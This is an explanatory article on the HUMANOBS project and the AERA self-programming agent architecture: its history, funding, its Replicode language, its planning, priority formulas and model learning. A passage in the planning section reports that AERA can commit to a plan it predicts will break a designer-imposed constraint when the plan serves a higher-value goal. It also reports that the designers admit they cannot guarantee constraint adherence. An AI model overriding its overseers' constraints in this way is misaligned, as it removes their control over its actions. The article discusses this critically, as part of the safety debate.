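# HUMANOBS, AERA and Replicode: an agent that writes its own programs by watching people

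## The HUMANOBS project and the idea behind it

HUMANOBS was a European research project in artificial intelligence that Reykjavik University in Iceland coordinated from January 2009 to June 2012. The name stands for "Humanoids that Learn Socio-Communicative Skills by Observation". Its researchers wanted to build an animated television host that would learn to interview guests by watching people do it. The project produced the software AERA and Replicode. AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, is a design for agents whose knowledge consists of many small programs, which the agents themselves add, test and delete as they run. Replicode is the programming language for those programs.

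The work centred on CADIA, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents, a laboratory at the university. Its co-founder Kristinn R. Thórisson led the project. He had spent nearly two decades building systems that combine many separate abilities, including software that let Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children. Eric Nivel, who conceived AERA with him, had developed Ikon Flux, a framework for programs made of hundreds of thousands of tiny parts. As Thórisson recounts in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), a system based on Ikon Flux took part in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005.

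### What the team promised

In its project description for the EU, available on CORDIS, the public register of EU-funded research, the team planned an agent that would host a 10-minute television programme and interview human guests using speech and gestures of the face, body, arms and hands. By the end of the project, the agent's social skills would be "comparable to an average human television show host", and the team would measure them by a formal method. The agent the team eventually tested had a narrower task. It learned from mock interviews about recycling cans and bottles, with a vocabulary of 100 words, according to an abstract in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*.

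The EU contributed €2,025,000. The *HUMANOBS* entry in a copy of the EU's open project data lists the total cost as €3,111,729. Six organisations shared the grant, and the amounts CORDIS lists for them add up to the EU's contribution.

| Partner | EU share | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik University, Iceland | €606,410 | Coordinator, through CADIA (Thórisson, Nivel, Helgi Páll Helgason) |
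| National Research Council (CNR), Italy | €349,013 | Research partner, through its cognitive science institute ISTC (Giovanni Pezzulo, Dimitri Ognibene) |
| Technical University of Madrid, Spain | €328,313 | Research partner, through the control laboratory ASLAB (Ricardo Sanz and others) |
| University of Palermo, Italy | €305,663 | Research partner (Haris Dindo, Antonio Chella) |
| SUPSI, Switzerland | €236,138 | Research partner, through the AI laboratory IDSIA (Bas Steunebrink, Jürgen Schmidhuber) |
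| Communicative Machines, United Kingdom | €199,463 | The only private company; it had worked with Thórisson on the ASIMO software |

### Why the host had to build itself

Conversation is hard to program because a host has to listen, watch the guest, choose words, point at things and start speaking at the right moment, all at once. The applicants told the EU that programming such skills by hand could take decades of person-years. They also conceded that the learning mechanisms that might replace the programmers were well beyond the state of the art.

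Thórisson had already run into this difficulty in his own systems. One of them was a radio-show host that learned, during a conversation, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Programs like this consist of modules that exchange messages, and his largest had more than 80, most of them a few pages of code. A module can adapt only in ways that its programmer foresaw. This design works poorly for what Thórisson calls transversal functions, abilities that involve every part of a mind. Learning is one such function. Attention is another, because it requires deciding, across the whole system, which processes should get computing time at any moment.

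Thórisson and his collaborators had spent a decade on the Constructionist Design Methodology, a method for assembling such systems faster. In his 2009 paper he judged that the gain was linear at best, while the hard-to-understand interactions between modules multiplied exponentially as a system grew. He concluded that researchers who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to learn many unrelated tasks, would have to stop designing the whole system from the top down. Instead, he argued, they should write the principles by which a system generates and organises its own code, and let it grow. He called building systems by hand "constructionist" and the alternative "constructivist".

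The second name alludes to Jean Piaget, the psychologist who held that children actively construct their own understanding. In the interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Thórisson told Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, that the link was abstract. He also credited his work with Nivel for his change of approach. He had first tried to extend the old method to an agent that must manage without its designers, but none of his adjustments worked.

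The more solid part of the argument is that large hand-built systems become brittle. Thórisson had built such systems himself, though he drew on only two from his own research and anticipated criticism for that. The claim that no such method can achieve general intelligence is more speculative, and he called it an operating assumption. The blog Conscious Entities remarked in 2010 that he gave no detailed recipe for constructivist projects, which he had already acknowledged. The 2009 paper lists topics to work on, such as a built-in sense of time, feedback loops, and components small and simple enough for the system itself to understand.

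The choice as Thórisson framed it also left out a third option, a system that learns without rewriting its own program. In 2014 he counted every existing approach to AI as constructionist, including non-symbolic ones such as neural networks. Large language models have since learned to converse from enormous bodies of text, without hand-written rules of dialogue or the kind of self-rewriting program he had in mind. The prospect of decades of hand-coding was therefore a good reason to want a learning system, but a weaker reason to want one that rewrites itself.

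### Starting from a seed

A constructivist system starts from a seed, a small body of knowledge and goals that people write by hand. The top-level goals, which the team calls drives, stay in force while the agent builds everything else from experience. The project's main design report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), calls the seed the Masterplan and states that no system facing the complexity of the real world can learn effectively from nothing. Programmers therefore write a new Masterplan for each domain.

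The Masterplan is "small" only in a relative sense. For the project's first prototype, it takes up about twenty pages in an annex to the report, and more than half of them concern speech. The team also let its agents rely on ready-made components for well-defined jobs, such as recognising speech or processing camera images. The agent had to learn by itself how to use these components in pursuit of a goal.

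The team took its working definition of intelligence from Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University: "to adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources". The definition is based on Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, which is that a real agent never knows everything relevant to its task and never has the time, memory or computing power to work everything out. The AERA team saw these shortages as the reason intelligence is necessary at all, whereas in many AI methods they are a nuisance to deal with later.

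Several design decisions follow from this. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) ask the agent for its best effort rather than optimal behaviour, since the best action may depend on facts it lacks or on calculations it has no time to finish. The agent must learn, plan and direct its attention concurrently, because the world keeps changing while it does each of these. It must hold beliefs that are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and drop less important goals when resources run short. In HUMANOBS, the agent had at most eight computers with eight processor cores each, not counting the machines that handled sound and images. It had to respond within half a second to five seconds, which the team considered reasonable by the standards of human conversation.

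### Autocatalytic, endogenous, reflective

The three adjectives in AERA's name describe what an agent needs to keep developing after its designers stop working on it. They are based on Nivel and Thórisson's strict 2009 definition of an autonomous system as one that is operationally and semantically closed.

Operational closure means that the system maintains its own components by running them. It adds and discards components as a side effect of normal operation, without a programmer stepping in. Suppose a virtual host watches an interview and forms a rule that a guest who hears a question will answer within two seconds. If the prediction keeps failing, the host drops the rule, using the same machinery it uses to conduct the interview. The team calls this property *autocatalytic*. The term comes from chemistry, where each substance in an autocatalytic set is produced with the help of others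 in the set. Similarly, the host's rule about where people look when they point could help it form another rule about what the word "this" refers to.

Semantic closure requires that the system be able to steer this reorganisation toward its goals, since it could otherwise rewrite its own code forever without getting better at anything. To do this it must be *reflective*, meaning that it has access to its own structure and activity in a form it can analyse. Suppose the host's goal is to avoid long silences, and one occurs. Unlike an ordinary program, a reflective host can use the record of its own operation to find which rule led it to wait, and change its use of that rule because silence defeats the goal.

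*Endogenous* means that behaviour arises from the system's internal workings and goals, without direct outside control. The OpenAERA *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system grows out of its own interaction with its environment. A producer who wants shorter questions can change a setting in a conventional program, but would have to ask an endogenous host, which would evaluate the request using what it already knows, as a human presenter would.

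This independence applies more to how the agent pursues its goals than to what those goals are. In *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, Thórisson assumes that a designer supplies the drives from outside, much as evolution gave living things the drive to survive. The AERA team also put the part that manages motivations out of the agent's reach, so that the agent could not get around its constraints by writing new code.

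Muehlhauser asked Thórisson in 2014 what this implied for safety. Thórisson expected such agents to be more predictable than ordinary software. He argued that hand-written programs contain mistakes that nobody can find in advance and that these programs cannot examine how they achieve their goals, whereas an agent like AERA can model itself and its makers can read its explicit logic. Muehlhauser replied that the concern of people such as Stephen Hawking probably came from the theoretical argument that a highly capable system may do harm in pursuit of its goals, not from worry about software bugs. He asked whether Thórisson's points undercut that argument too. Thórisson answered, "Yes, absolutely," and the interview ended there.

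That leaves the harder objection unanswered, because being able to read an agent's rules helps in finding errors but does not make a badly chosen drive a good one. Explicit logic does not make behaviour easy to predict either. Nivel and colleagues expect an agent to act differently when the same situation returns, because it will have learned something in between. Thórisson stressed that the work was unfinished and that he did not know whether AERA could reach even human-level intelligence.

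### Why a talk show

Nivel and colleagues write that they chose social communication only because its technical demands put a real-time system under stress. Despite the project's title, the team said it did not intend to produce a theory of how people learn to talk to each other. A system in a dialogue must handle sight and sound together, at a pace it does not set, and answer quickly, though a late reply does no lasting damage. Engineers call this soft real time, unlike the control of a car's brakes, where a missed deadline is a failure. The architecture was to contain nothing specific to conversation.

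Two side studies used other domains. One used the video game Pong, which depends almost entirely on timing and requires little planning. The other used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, to study how a machine might infer a player's goals from the moves it observes. Each study used a purpose-built design, and the team carried most of the results over into AERA.

AERA's designers are equally firm that it is not "biologically inspired" and that the project did not aim to model natural minds. This is slightly at odds with the borrowing from Piaget, and Thórisson first presented the constructivist programme in a keynote at a symposium on biologically inspired architectures. But it makes clear that AERA should be judged by whether it works, and works in more than one domain, rather than by its resemblance to a brain or a child.

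### After the grant

Work on AERA continued in Reykjavik after the EU funding ended in 2012. According to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, it is based at CADIA and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a research institute that Thórisson founded. IIIM has funded the work since 2012, and Cisco Systems, an American network-equipment company, has also funded it since 2019. The developers release the software under an open licence with an unusual condition, the CADIA Clause. Thórisson wrote the clause, which forbids using the software to invade privacy, violate human rights, cause bodily or emotional distress, or prepare for war.

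At some point AERA acquired a second expansion, Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, which the project's website now puts first. The new name refers to reasoning from experience rather than self-production. The old expansion still appears in the public code repository, where IIIM also keeps a checklist of functions. Many are ticked as "demonstrated", but resolving conflicting predictions is among those that are not.

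The Cisco connection also led to Ethosight, a video-analysis system that uses reasoning to refine what neural networks detect in a scene. In *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson*, Thórisson presents it as possibly the first system to show cumulative learning, the ability to keep improving its knowledge of a thing over time. He does not name AERA as one of its parts. In the same posts, he argues that mainstream AI is too opaque to govern and that its statistical basis leaves it unable to do most tasks. An IIIM report urges the Nordic countries to invest in transparent systems that need little data.

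The group around AERA has changed almost completely. Nivel and the IDSIA researcher Steunebrink last appear in OpenAERA's *Publications* on papers from 2016. Thórisson's more recent co-authors are Leonard Eberding, Arash Sheikhlar, J. Thompson and Hugo Latapie of Cisco. Sheikhlar completed a doctorate on causal generalisation in 2024. The same year, Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson won a best-paper award from the AGI Society, which organises the field's main conference series.

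That conference was held at Reykjavik University from 10 to 13 August 2025, as IceNews reported in *AI event*. Thórisson and Eberding, by then a doctoral student at CADIA, both gave keynotes. The proceedings contain two papers co-written by Thórisson, which dblp lists under *18th AGI 2025*. One, in the first volume, is about "bad reasoners" and the Turing test's legacy, and the other, in the second, sets out requirements for artificial engineers. Neither has AERA in its title. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives 27 to 31 July as the dates of the next meeting. The conference website, the AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, mentions the two Reykjavik researchers only among the previous year's speakers.

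## How AERA represents knowledge and decides what to do

An AERA agent acts by running the small programs that make up its knowledge. Nivel and Thórisson designed Replicode, the language of these programs, so that a machine could write in it. When an agent meets something its programmers did not foresee, it has to write new code about it using what it already understands. According to OpenAERA's *Replicode*, the language therefore has to be simple enough for an agent that knows little and flexible enough for its knowledge to keep growing.

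### Replicode

A Replicode program contains a pattern, such as "an object is at some position", and runs whenever matching data appears in memory. In most languages, by contrast, a program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. A Replicode program's output goes into the same memory, where it can trigger other programs. All programs run in parallel, and there are no loops. Replicode also has no "or" operator, so a programmer who wants the same reaction to a question or a pointing gesture writes two programs.

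*Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013) specifies a language in which programs are data. The programs share a workspace with everything else the agent knows, so one program can match its pattern against another program's code or produce a new program that starts running immediately.

Each item of data in this workspace has a limited lifetime. When it expires, the executive, the fixed part of AERA that matches patterns and runs programs, deletes it. Programs can extend an item's lifetime but cannot edit its content, so when a ball moves, the agent receives a new record of its position and the old one eventually expires.

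Each time a program produces something, the executive also adds a record of the program, its inputs and its outputs to the workspace. These records are ordinary data, so the agent can look for regularities in its own activity the same way it looks for them in what it sees and hears.

A very small team wrote Replicode, and OpenAERA calls it "neither a fully-implemented nor fully-explored approach". It has no manuals or support, and OpenAERA advises programmers to study the code on GitHub. The most detailed descriptions of the language and of AERA's decision-making date from 2013, so the current software may differ from them.

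### Facts and states

AERA's basic unit of knowledge is the fact. A fact has some content, such as "entity 12 has the colour blue", a likelihood between 0 and 1, and a time interval during which the agent treats the content as true. A reading from a sensor enters memory with a likelihood of 1 and an interval of a single moment. A counter-fact records that something did not occur during an interval. The agent can keep two facts that contradict each other.

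Goals and predictions are facts that point to other facts. Each therefore has two time intervals, one for the goal or prediction itself and one for the state it refers to. For example, an agent can have, for the next ten seconds, the goal that a cube be on the left side of the table a minute from now.

A composite state joins several facts that hold at the same time. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a bus, which an agent might recognise by its colour, line number and licence plate. When all the parts of the pattern match, the executive adds a new fact that such a bus is present. The new fact's likelihood is the lowest among the parts, and its time interval is the period in which they overlap. If the agent is sure of the colour and licence plate but gives the line number a likelihood of 0.6, the new fact also gets 0.6.

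### A model, line by line

Models hold the agent's knowledge of cause and effect. The language specification includes a short model, M0, for lifting a hand. In the code, a colon after a name marks a variable, a double colon means "ignore the rest", and arithmetic signs come before the numbers they apply to.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `M0:(mdl [p0:] []` | M0 is a model. Another model has to supply `p0`, the hand's starting position. |
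| `(fact (cmd lift_hand [a_hand: a_distance:] :) t0: t0: ::)` | Left-hand pattern, the cause: at time `t0` there is a command to lift some hand by some distance. |
| `(fact (mk.val a_hand position p1: ::) t1: t1: ::)` | Right-hand pattern, the effect: at time `t1` the same hand is at position `p1`. |
| `t1:(+ t0 SAMPLING_PERIOD)` | Forward: the effect follows the command after a fixed period, which the programmer sets. |
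| `p1:(+ p0 a_distance)` | Forward: the new position is the old one plus the distance. |
| `a_distance:(- p1 p0)` | Backward: the distance to command is the desired position minus the present one. |
| `t0:(- t1 SAMPLING_PERIOD)` | Backward: the command has to go out that same period before the desired time. |
| `[stdin])` | The output goes to a section of memory called `stdin`. |

AERA can therefore use the same model to predict and to act. Suppose the hand is at height 10. Given a command to lift it by 15, AERA runs M0 forward and predicts that the hand will be at 25. Given the goal of having the hand at 25, it runs M0 backward and derives the command to lift it by 15. In the 2013 software, a model's equations could contain only linear functions like the ones in this example.

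M0 cannot run until it has a starting position. The specification supplies this through a second model, M1, whose left-hand side is a composite state in which an object is a hand and is at position `p0`. M1's right-hand side is the successful running of M0 from that position. M1 is a pre-condition, a model that predicts whether another model will succeed or fail.

Pre-conditions let an agent keep a general model and add the circumstances in which it works. A positive pre-condition predicts that the model will succeed, and a negative one predicts that it will fail. A model with only positive pre-conditions can run if at least one applies, while a model with only negative ones can run if none applies. When predictions of success and failure compete, the executive compares the strongest on each side and runs the model only if success has the higher likelihood. The executive still computes what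 a blocked model would have predicted, without releasing the result to other programs, so it can check whether blocking the model was right.

### Moving a cube

Suppose an interviewer asks the agent to put a blue cube in a certain spot. Nivel and colleagues list the models their first prototype used for such tasks, and these are enough to trace the reasoning in slightly simplified form. Backward chaining starts from a drive, one of the top-level goals in the seed:

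1. The drive itself is not something the agent can observe. A hand-written model connects it to something observable, the interviewer saying "thank you", and this becomes the first sub-goal.
2. The prototype had learned that an interviewer thanks an interviewee who pursues the task the interviewer has in mind. From this it derives the sub-goal of having the cube in the requested spot.
3. Another model predicts that an object attached to a hand will be where the hand is. The agent now needs the cube attached to its hand, and its hand at the spot.
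4. A grab command attaches an object to the hand, but it has a pre-condition: hand and cube have to be in the same place. The agent therefore needs its hand at the cube.
5. The model for moving a hand turns this into a motor command with a target position and a deadline.

The agent carries out the plan in the opposite order. It first moves its hand to the cube, then grabs the cube and moves its hand to the spot. A command is technically a request, and the device that receives it reports what it actually did. If the agent requests a movement beyond the hardware's range, the device reports a smaller one.

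Forward chaining begins at the sensors, which in the prototype reported the positions of objects five times a second. When the hand and the cube are reported at the same position, those two facts complete a composite state. This triggers the pre-condition for grabbing, which predicts that a grab would now succeed. Once the device reports a grab, the grab model predicts that the hand and the cube are attached. The models for attached objects and for moving hands then predict where the cube will end up.

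Forward and backward chaining run at the same time and depend on each other. Backward chaining cannot produce the grab command until forward chaining has predicted that grabbing will work.

The agent also runs its models backward when no goal is involved. If it sees a cube attached to someone else's hand, it uses the grab model to assume that the person grabbed it.

### Simulating a plan before acting on it

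Several models can lead to the same effect, so backward chaining usually produces more sub-goals than the agent should pursue. The executive first marks these sub-goals as simulations. It sets aside part of the time left before the goal's deadline and spends the first half of that time chaining backward to further sub-goals. In the second half, it treats the deepest sub-goals as achieved and chains forward to find the consequences, including any effects on the agent's other goals.

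Suppose the agent is holding a ball in its right hand, because another goal requires it, and could fetch the cube with either hand. In simulation, the right-handed plan makes the agent let go of the ball. The executive then compares the expected values of the two goals, a measure explained below. If holding the ball has the higher value, the executive cancels the right-handed plan. The left-handed plan does not threaten any goal, so the agent can commit to it. The executive also drops a plan if it predicts success by another route with a higher expected value. According to the main AERA report, the executive decides only when the time window for the plan's motor command opens, which leaves as much time as possible for simulation.

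AERA treats the constraints that designers place on an agent as goals to avoid certain states, and these compete with the agent's other goals. Under the rule just described, an agent can commit to a plan that it predicts will break a constraint if the plan serves a goal of higher expected value. Under the stricter rule in the language specification, the agent discards any plan that would defeat a goal it has already committed to. Even then, it can break a constraint if its predictions are wrong. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that AERA will achieve its goals or respect its constraints, and call this a "severe limitation" for mission-critical uses.

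Simulations can also contradict each other. When they do, under the specification, AERA keeps the prediction with the highest likelihood. This is the function that IIIM has not yet ticked off on its checklist.

### Deciding which job comes first

Whenever an input matches a program's pattern, the executive creates a job, which is a request to process that input with that program. An agent in a busy environment has far more jobs than its processors can handle, so the executive gives each chaining job a priority and updates it frequently. The processors take the highest-priority jobs first. Nivel and colleagues define the quantities as follows.

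| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Urgency of an input | 1 − time left ÷ (longest time left for any input + U) |
| Reliability of a model | correct predictions ÷ (total predictions + 1) |
| Likelihood of a goal or prediction | product of the reliabilities of the models that led to it |
| Expected value | urgency × likelihood |
| Utility of a model in forward chaining | highest expected value among its unachieved goals ÷ highest such value for any model |
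| Utility of a model in backward chaining | highest expected value among its predictions ÷ highest such value for any model |
| Priority of a job | utility of the model × expected value of the input |

U is a small positive number that keeps the input with the most distant deadline from having an urgency of zero. As printed, the formula gives the maximum urgency of 1 to an input whose deadline has passed. According to the text of the same report, a goal's urgency falls to zero when its deadline passes, so the formula seems to leave out a step.

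To see how the numbers combine, take the prediction that the cube will reach its spot, and suppose that it depends on two models. The grab model has been right 9 times in 11 tries, which gives a reliability of 9/12, or 0.75. This is a little below its raw success rate of 0.82, because the added 1 in the formula counts against inexperience. A model with one correct prediction out of one gets only 0.5, while a model with 99 out of 99 gets 0.99. (The language specification uses the raw success rate, without the added 1.)

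If the model for attached objects has a reliability of 0.5, the prediction's likelihood is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Suppose its deadline is 1 second away, the most distant deadline in the system is 4.9 seconds away, and U is 0.1 seconds. The urgency is then 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and the expected value is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30.

Now suppose the prediction fits the left-hand pattern of a third model. The most valuable unachieved goal this model has produced is worth 0.4, and the highest such value for any model is 0.5. Its utility is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the job of running it on the prediction has a priority of 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24.

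Because AERA multiplies reliabilities, the likelihood of a conclusion falls quickly as the chain of reasoning gets longer. A chain of five models, each with a reliability of 0.75, gives a likelihood of about 0.24, which favours short plans. The multiplication also treats the models' errors as independent, although two models that rely on the same faulty camera will tend to fail together. Nivel and Thórisson caution that the likelihood attached to a fact is not a probability.

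AERA adjusts the likelihood of a goal to account for predictions. If the interviewer is already reaching for the cube and will probably put it in the right spot, the expected value of the agent doing so goes down.

In decision theory, expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good the outcome would be, but AERA's formula for expected value has no separate term for how good it would be. Programmers can give a drive more weight by raising its starting likelihood, which carries over to its sub-goals under the language specification. An easy goal with a close deadline may still outrank a more important one that is harder to reach.

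### Attention and planning without modules

AERA addresses Thórisson's complaint about modules by letting abilities such as attention arise from the scheduling of jobs. The agent attends to an input to the extent that high-priority jobs are processing it. The priority of forward chaining depends partly on the agent's goals, so the agent mostly makes predictions relevant to them. The priority of backward chaining depends partly on predictions, so the agent favours goals that its models can connect to the present situation. The agent can also direct its attention outward by sending commands to a camera or other sensor. Planning is likewise the combined result of many small chaining jobs.

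AERA can learn the models that make up its plans, and it uses the same models for prediction. In that sense, Nivel and colleagues are right to state in their design report that AERA has no component called "planner". But the procedure for simulating plans and choosing among them is fixed code in the executive, and the agent cannot learn a better one. The language specification also hides the simulations from the agent, so although AERA was designed to examine its own operation, it cannot examine how it weighs its options. The design report also describes an auto-focus component that looks much like a simple attention module, since it discards sensor inputs that have no value in common with any current goal or prediction.

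The approach has a clearer advantage when computing power runs short. A conventional real-time controller has a fixed set of tasks, and its engineers prove in advance that it can finish them all on time. AERA works on its most valuable jobs first and lets the others wait. Many of the waiting jobs become irrelevant, and the executive cancels them. When computing power is plentiful again, the agent can return to less pressing goals and more speculative reasoning.

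The executive also measures how late jobs are running and how many it has cancelled. The agent, or a second AERA system supervising it, can use these figures to lighten the load by:

- ignoring facts, goals and predictions of low likelihood, which shortens chains of reasoning
- demanding higher reliability from models, so that fewer of them run
- deleting models that have gone unused for the longest time
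- simulating less far ahead
- giving some drives a lower priority.

Each of these saves time but has a drawback. An agent that looks less far ahead, for example, may miss a conflict between two plans. The software could already monitor itself in this way in 2013, but S1, the agent in the interview experiments, did not use this ability to control itself. *Anytime Bounded Rationality* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same problem with a value-driven model of control, in which an agent maintains and revises several courses of action at once as its knowledge and resources vary. An "anytime" method gives a usable answer whenever it has to stop, and a better one if it has longer.

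### Soar and NARS

Soar, a rule-based architecture associated with the American computer scientist John Laird, is one of the best-known earlier attempts to build a complete mind rather than a single ability. Nivel and colleagues object that Soar considers only one sub-state at a time, does not apply its operators in parallel and cannot reason about the times attached to its knowledge. They also say that it treats what it knows as simply true and cannot reason about its own operation. They conclude that managing limited resources was not one of its designers' goals. Nivel and colleagues built a rival system, and they compared the two designs without testing them on a common task.

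The AERA team has more in common with Pei Wang, whose definition of intelligence they adopted, and his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Like AERA, NARS derives its beliefs from experience, and its reasoning depends on how it allocates computing time. The AERA team concedes that NARS supports a richer set of inferences, including analogy and the recognition of similar or equivalent things, and is better at abstraction.

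AERA's main advantage, in their view, is its handling of time. Every fact in AERA has a time interval. The logic of NARS has nine levels and introduces time only at the seventh, and the 2013 software reached only the sixth. They argued that this made NARS hard to use for controlling machinery in real time. Since they expected a full version of NARS within months or years, they proposed comparing the two systems by experiment, which they thought would settle more than theoretical debate.

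## How AERA writes, tests and deletes its own models

In the 2013 software, an AERA agent learns from surprise by looking for new causes in two cases: when one of its predictions fails, and when it reaches a goal that none of its models predicted it would reach.

Suppose an agent's goal is to hear an interviewer say "thank you", and it is watching someone else respond to the interviewer's requests. The interviewer points at a spot on the table and says "put it there". The interviewee puts a cube on the spot and looks up, and the interviewer says "thank you". The agent has to work out what caused the "thank you".

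### From a surprise to a new model

For every goal and every prediction, the executive creates a small program called a targeted pattern extractor. Nivel and colleagues describe how it collects inputs until the deadline of its goal or prediction. If the outcome was no surprise, its work ends there. Otherwise it goes through these steps:

1. It discards inputs that have already triggered a model or completed a composite state, since the agent can already make some sense of them.
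2. It sorts the remaining inputs by time and tries each one as a possible cause. If several inputs overlap in time, it joins them into a new composite state.
3. It replaces specific values with variables. The possible cause becomes the left-hand pattern of a new model, and the surprising event becomes the right-hand pattern.
4. It looks for equations, called guards, that connect the variables on the two sides.
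5. If a variable still has no value, it uses an older input to build a second model that supplies one. This second model becomes a pre-condition of the first.
6. It deletes any model that cannot tell when its prediction should come true, because the agent could never check such a model.

In the interview, the agent might form a model in which putting an object somewhere leads to thanks. That model doesn't specify the position, which the earlier pointing gesture can supply. After a failed prediction, the agent follows nearly the same procedure, but the second model is a negative pre-condition, which blocks the first in similar circumstances.

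The executive has a short list of templates for guards, all of them linear functions that also work in reverse. One adds a fixed delay. Another computes a new position as the old position plus speed multiplied by time, and others add a constant or multiply by one. A single event often fits several templates. If a ball moving at 5 units per second goes from position 10 to position 20 in two seconds, the speed rule fits, but so do "double the position" and "add 10". If the next ball starts at 30 and moves at 3 units per second for two seconds, the three rules predict 36, 60 and 40, and the agent can see which one is right.

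Learning competes with the agent's other jobs for computing time. The priority of learning from a failed prediction depends on how far the success rate for that kind of prediction has fallen below its best level so far. If the agent's predictions about a guest's answers used to be right 90% of the time and are now right 60% of the time, finding out why has a high priority. If they have always been right 60% of the time, the priority is zero. This keeps the agent from wasting effort on random events, but also gives it no reason to work on something it has always been bad at.

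For goals, an unexplained rise in the success rate is supposed to provide the incentive. But the printed formula subtracts the highest rate so far, including the present one, so the result can never be positive and the agent would never learn from a success. Elsewhere in the report, Nivel and colleagues describe the incentive as proportional to the rate of change, which would work.

### When the earlier event is not the cause

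The extractor relies on a simple heuristic, "time precedence indicates causality". Nivel and colleagues concede that this is much closer to guessing than to proving. In the example, the interviewee looked up just before the interviewer said "thank you", so the agent may also conclude that looking up causes the interviewer to say it. If interviewees always look up after placing an object, the model based on looking up and the one based on placing the object will predict equally well as long as the agent only watches.

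Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models*, argue that an agent can correct such mistakes by acting on its models. They consider a cause with two effects that appear together, such as a switch that turns on a lamp and a fan. A model in which the lamp starts the fan will predict correctly whenever someone uses the switch. But if the agent wants the fan running and lights the lamp with a battery, the fan stays still. They conclude that the agent will delete the false models and keep those in which the switch is the cause.

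Whether this happens depends on how often the agent acts. AERA's reliability score, as defined in 2013, counts all of a model's predictions together. If the lamp model has been right 90 times while the agent watched and wrong 9 times when it acted, its reliability is still 90/100, or 0.9. The agent would have to learn a pre-condition that blocks the model whenever the lamp gets its power from somewhere else. An agent that learns by watching, like the one in the interview experiments, cannot run this kind of test until it takes part.

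### Which bus goes to the university

A new model often applies too widely because its patterns contain variables in place of values. Nivel and colleagues show how the agent narrows the model, using an example in which the agent wants to take a bus to Reykjavik University. Its model, M0, predicts that any bus will go there, whatever its colour, number or licence plate. The agent then observes four buses.

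| Colour | Number | Licence plate | Reached the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 19 | SX445 | Yes |
| Yellow | 19 | KH203 | Yes |
| Yellow | 14 | PK238 | No |
| Yellow | 15 | UH714 | No |

After the first bus, the agent adds a pre-condition that permits M0 for a yellow number 19 with the plate SX445. This is too narrow, because the agent may never see that bus again. When the second bus also reaches the university, the agent compares the two. Only the plates differ, so it writes a more general pre-condition, with a variable in place of the plate, that permits M0 for any yellow number 19. This rule has succeeded in both observations, but its reliability is 2/3 because AERA's formula divides the number of successes by the number of observations plus 1.

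The agent treats the failures the same way. Buses 14 and 15 differ in both number and plate, so it infers a general rule that M0 fails for any yellow bus. This rule accounts for two of the four observations, which gives it a reliability of 2/5. The rule about number 19 buses still has two successes, but the total is now four, so the agent lowers its reliability from 2/3 to 2/5.

The fall is odd because the rule about number 19 buses has not been wrong. It happens because Nivel and colleagues count all four runs of M0, including the two with buses that the rule does not cover. If they had counted only number 19 buses, the rule's reliability would have stayed at 2/3. With all four runs counted, the two general rules are tied, and a yellow number 19 bus fits both. The agent therefore adds another model, which stops the rule against yellow buses from overriding the rule about number 19 buses.

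The agent can then simplify what it knows. When it plans a trip, it ignores sub-goals that still contain a variable, so it stops looking for a particular licence plate. M0 cannot run without a plate, so if the agent reaches the university anyway, the success is unexpected, and the pattern extractor writes a new model that mentions only colour and number. This one model covers what previously took four. It keeps the colour because every bus in the example was yellow, and the agent has no evidence about a green number 19.

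### Silencing and deleting models

Every prediction also gets a monitor, a program that gathers evidence until the deadline. The strongest piece of evidence determines whether the prediction counts as right. If there is no evidence, the monitor records a failure, and the executive cancels everything the agent had concluded from that prediction. An overloaded agent can therefore lower its rating of a good model because it didn't process the evidence in time.

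AERA has two reliability thresholds for its models. When a model's reliability falls below the higher threshold, the executive silences it. A silenced model keeps making predictions and the monitors keep checking them, but other models cannot use those predictions and the agent stops using the model to pursue goals. If its reliability recovers, the model returns to normal use. If it falls below the lower threshold, the executive deletes the model and the programs that managed its predictions.

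A model's reliability changes slowly once the model has a long record. Suppose the higher threshold is 0.5 and a model has been right 90 times out of 100. It would have to fail 80 more times in a row before the executive silenced it, even if the world had changed permanently. Nivel and colleagues solve this by calculating a temporary reliability from a fixed, smaller number of observations. If the record counted as 9 out of 10, eight failures in a row would be enough to silence the model.

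In the 2013 design, new models join the working ones immediately, with a low reliability. Thórisson and Talbot describe a more cautious arrangement, in which the agent first tries out variants of its models in a sandbox. It writes a more specific variant after a wrong prediction and a more general one after a correct prediction. It can also compress a chain of models into one to save computing time. The working models stay in use while the agent checks what each variant would have predicted, and it adopts a variant only if it does better. Thórisson and Talbot cite earlier papers as evidence that their methods work and report no new experiment.

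### Experience in place of proof

The AERA team calls this whole process bounded recursive self-improvement. It is recursive because better models help the agent pick out the events most worth learning from, which leads to better models.

Nivel and colleagues contrast AERA with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also worked on AERA. A Gödel machine has one program that solves tasks and another that searches for ways to rewrite the system. It may make a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial and better than continuing to search. The proof must also show that all later rewrites will remain beneficial by the machine's original measure of success. Nivel and colleagues think the search for such proofs probably takes too much computation to be practical, and nobody had built a Gödel machine when they wrote.

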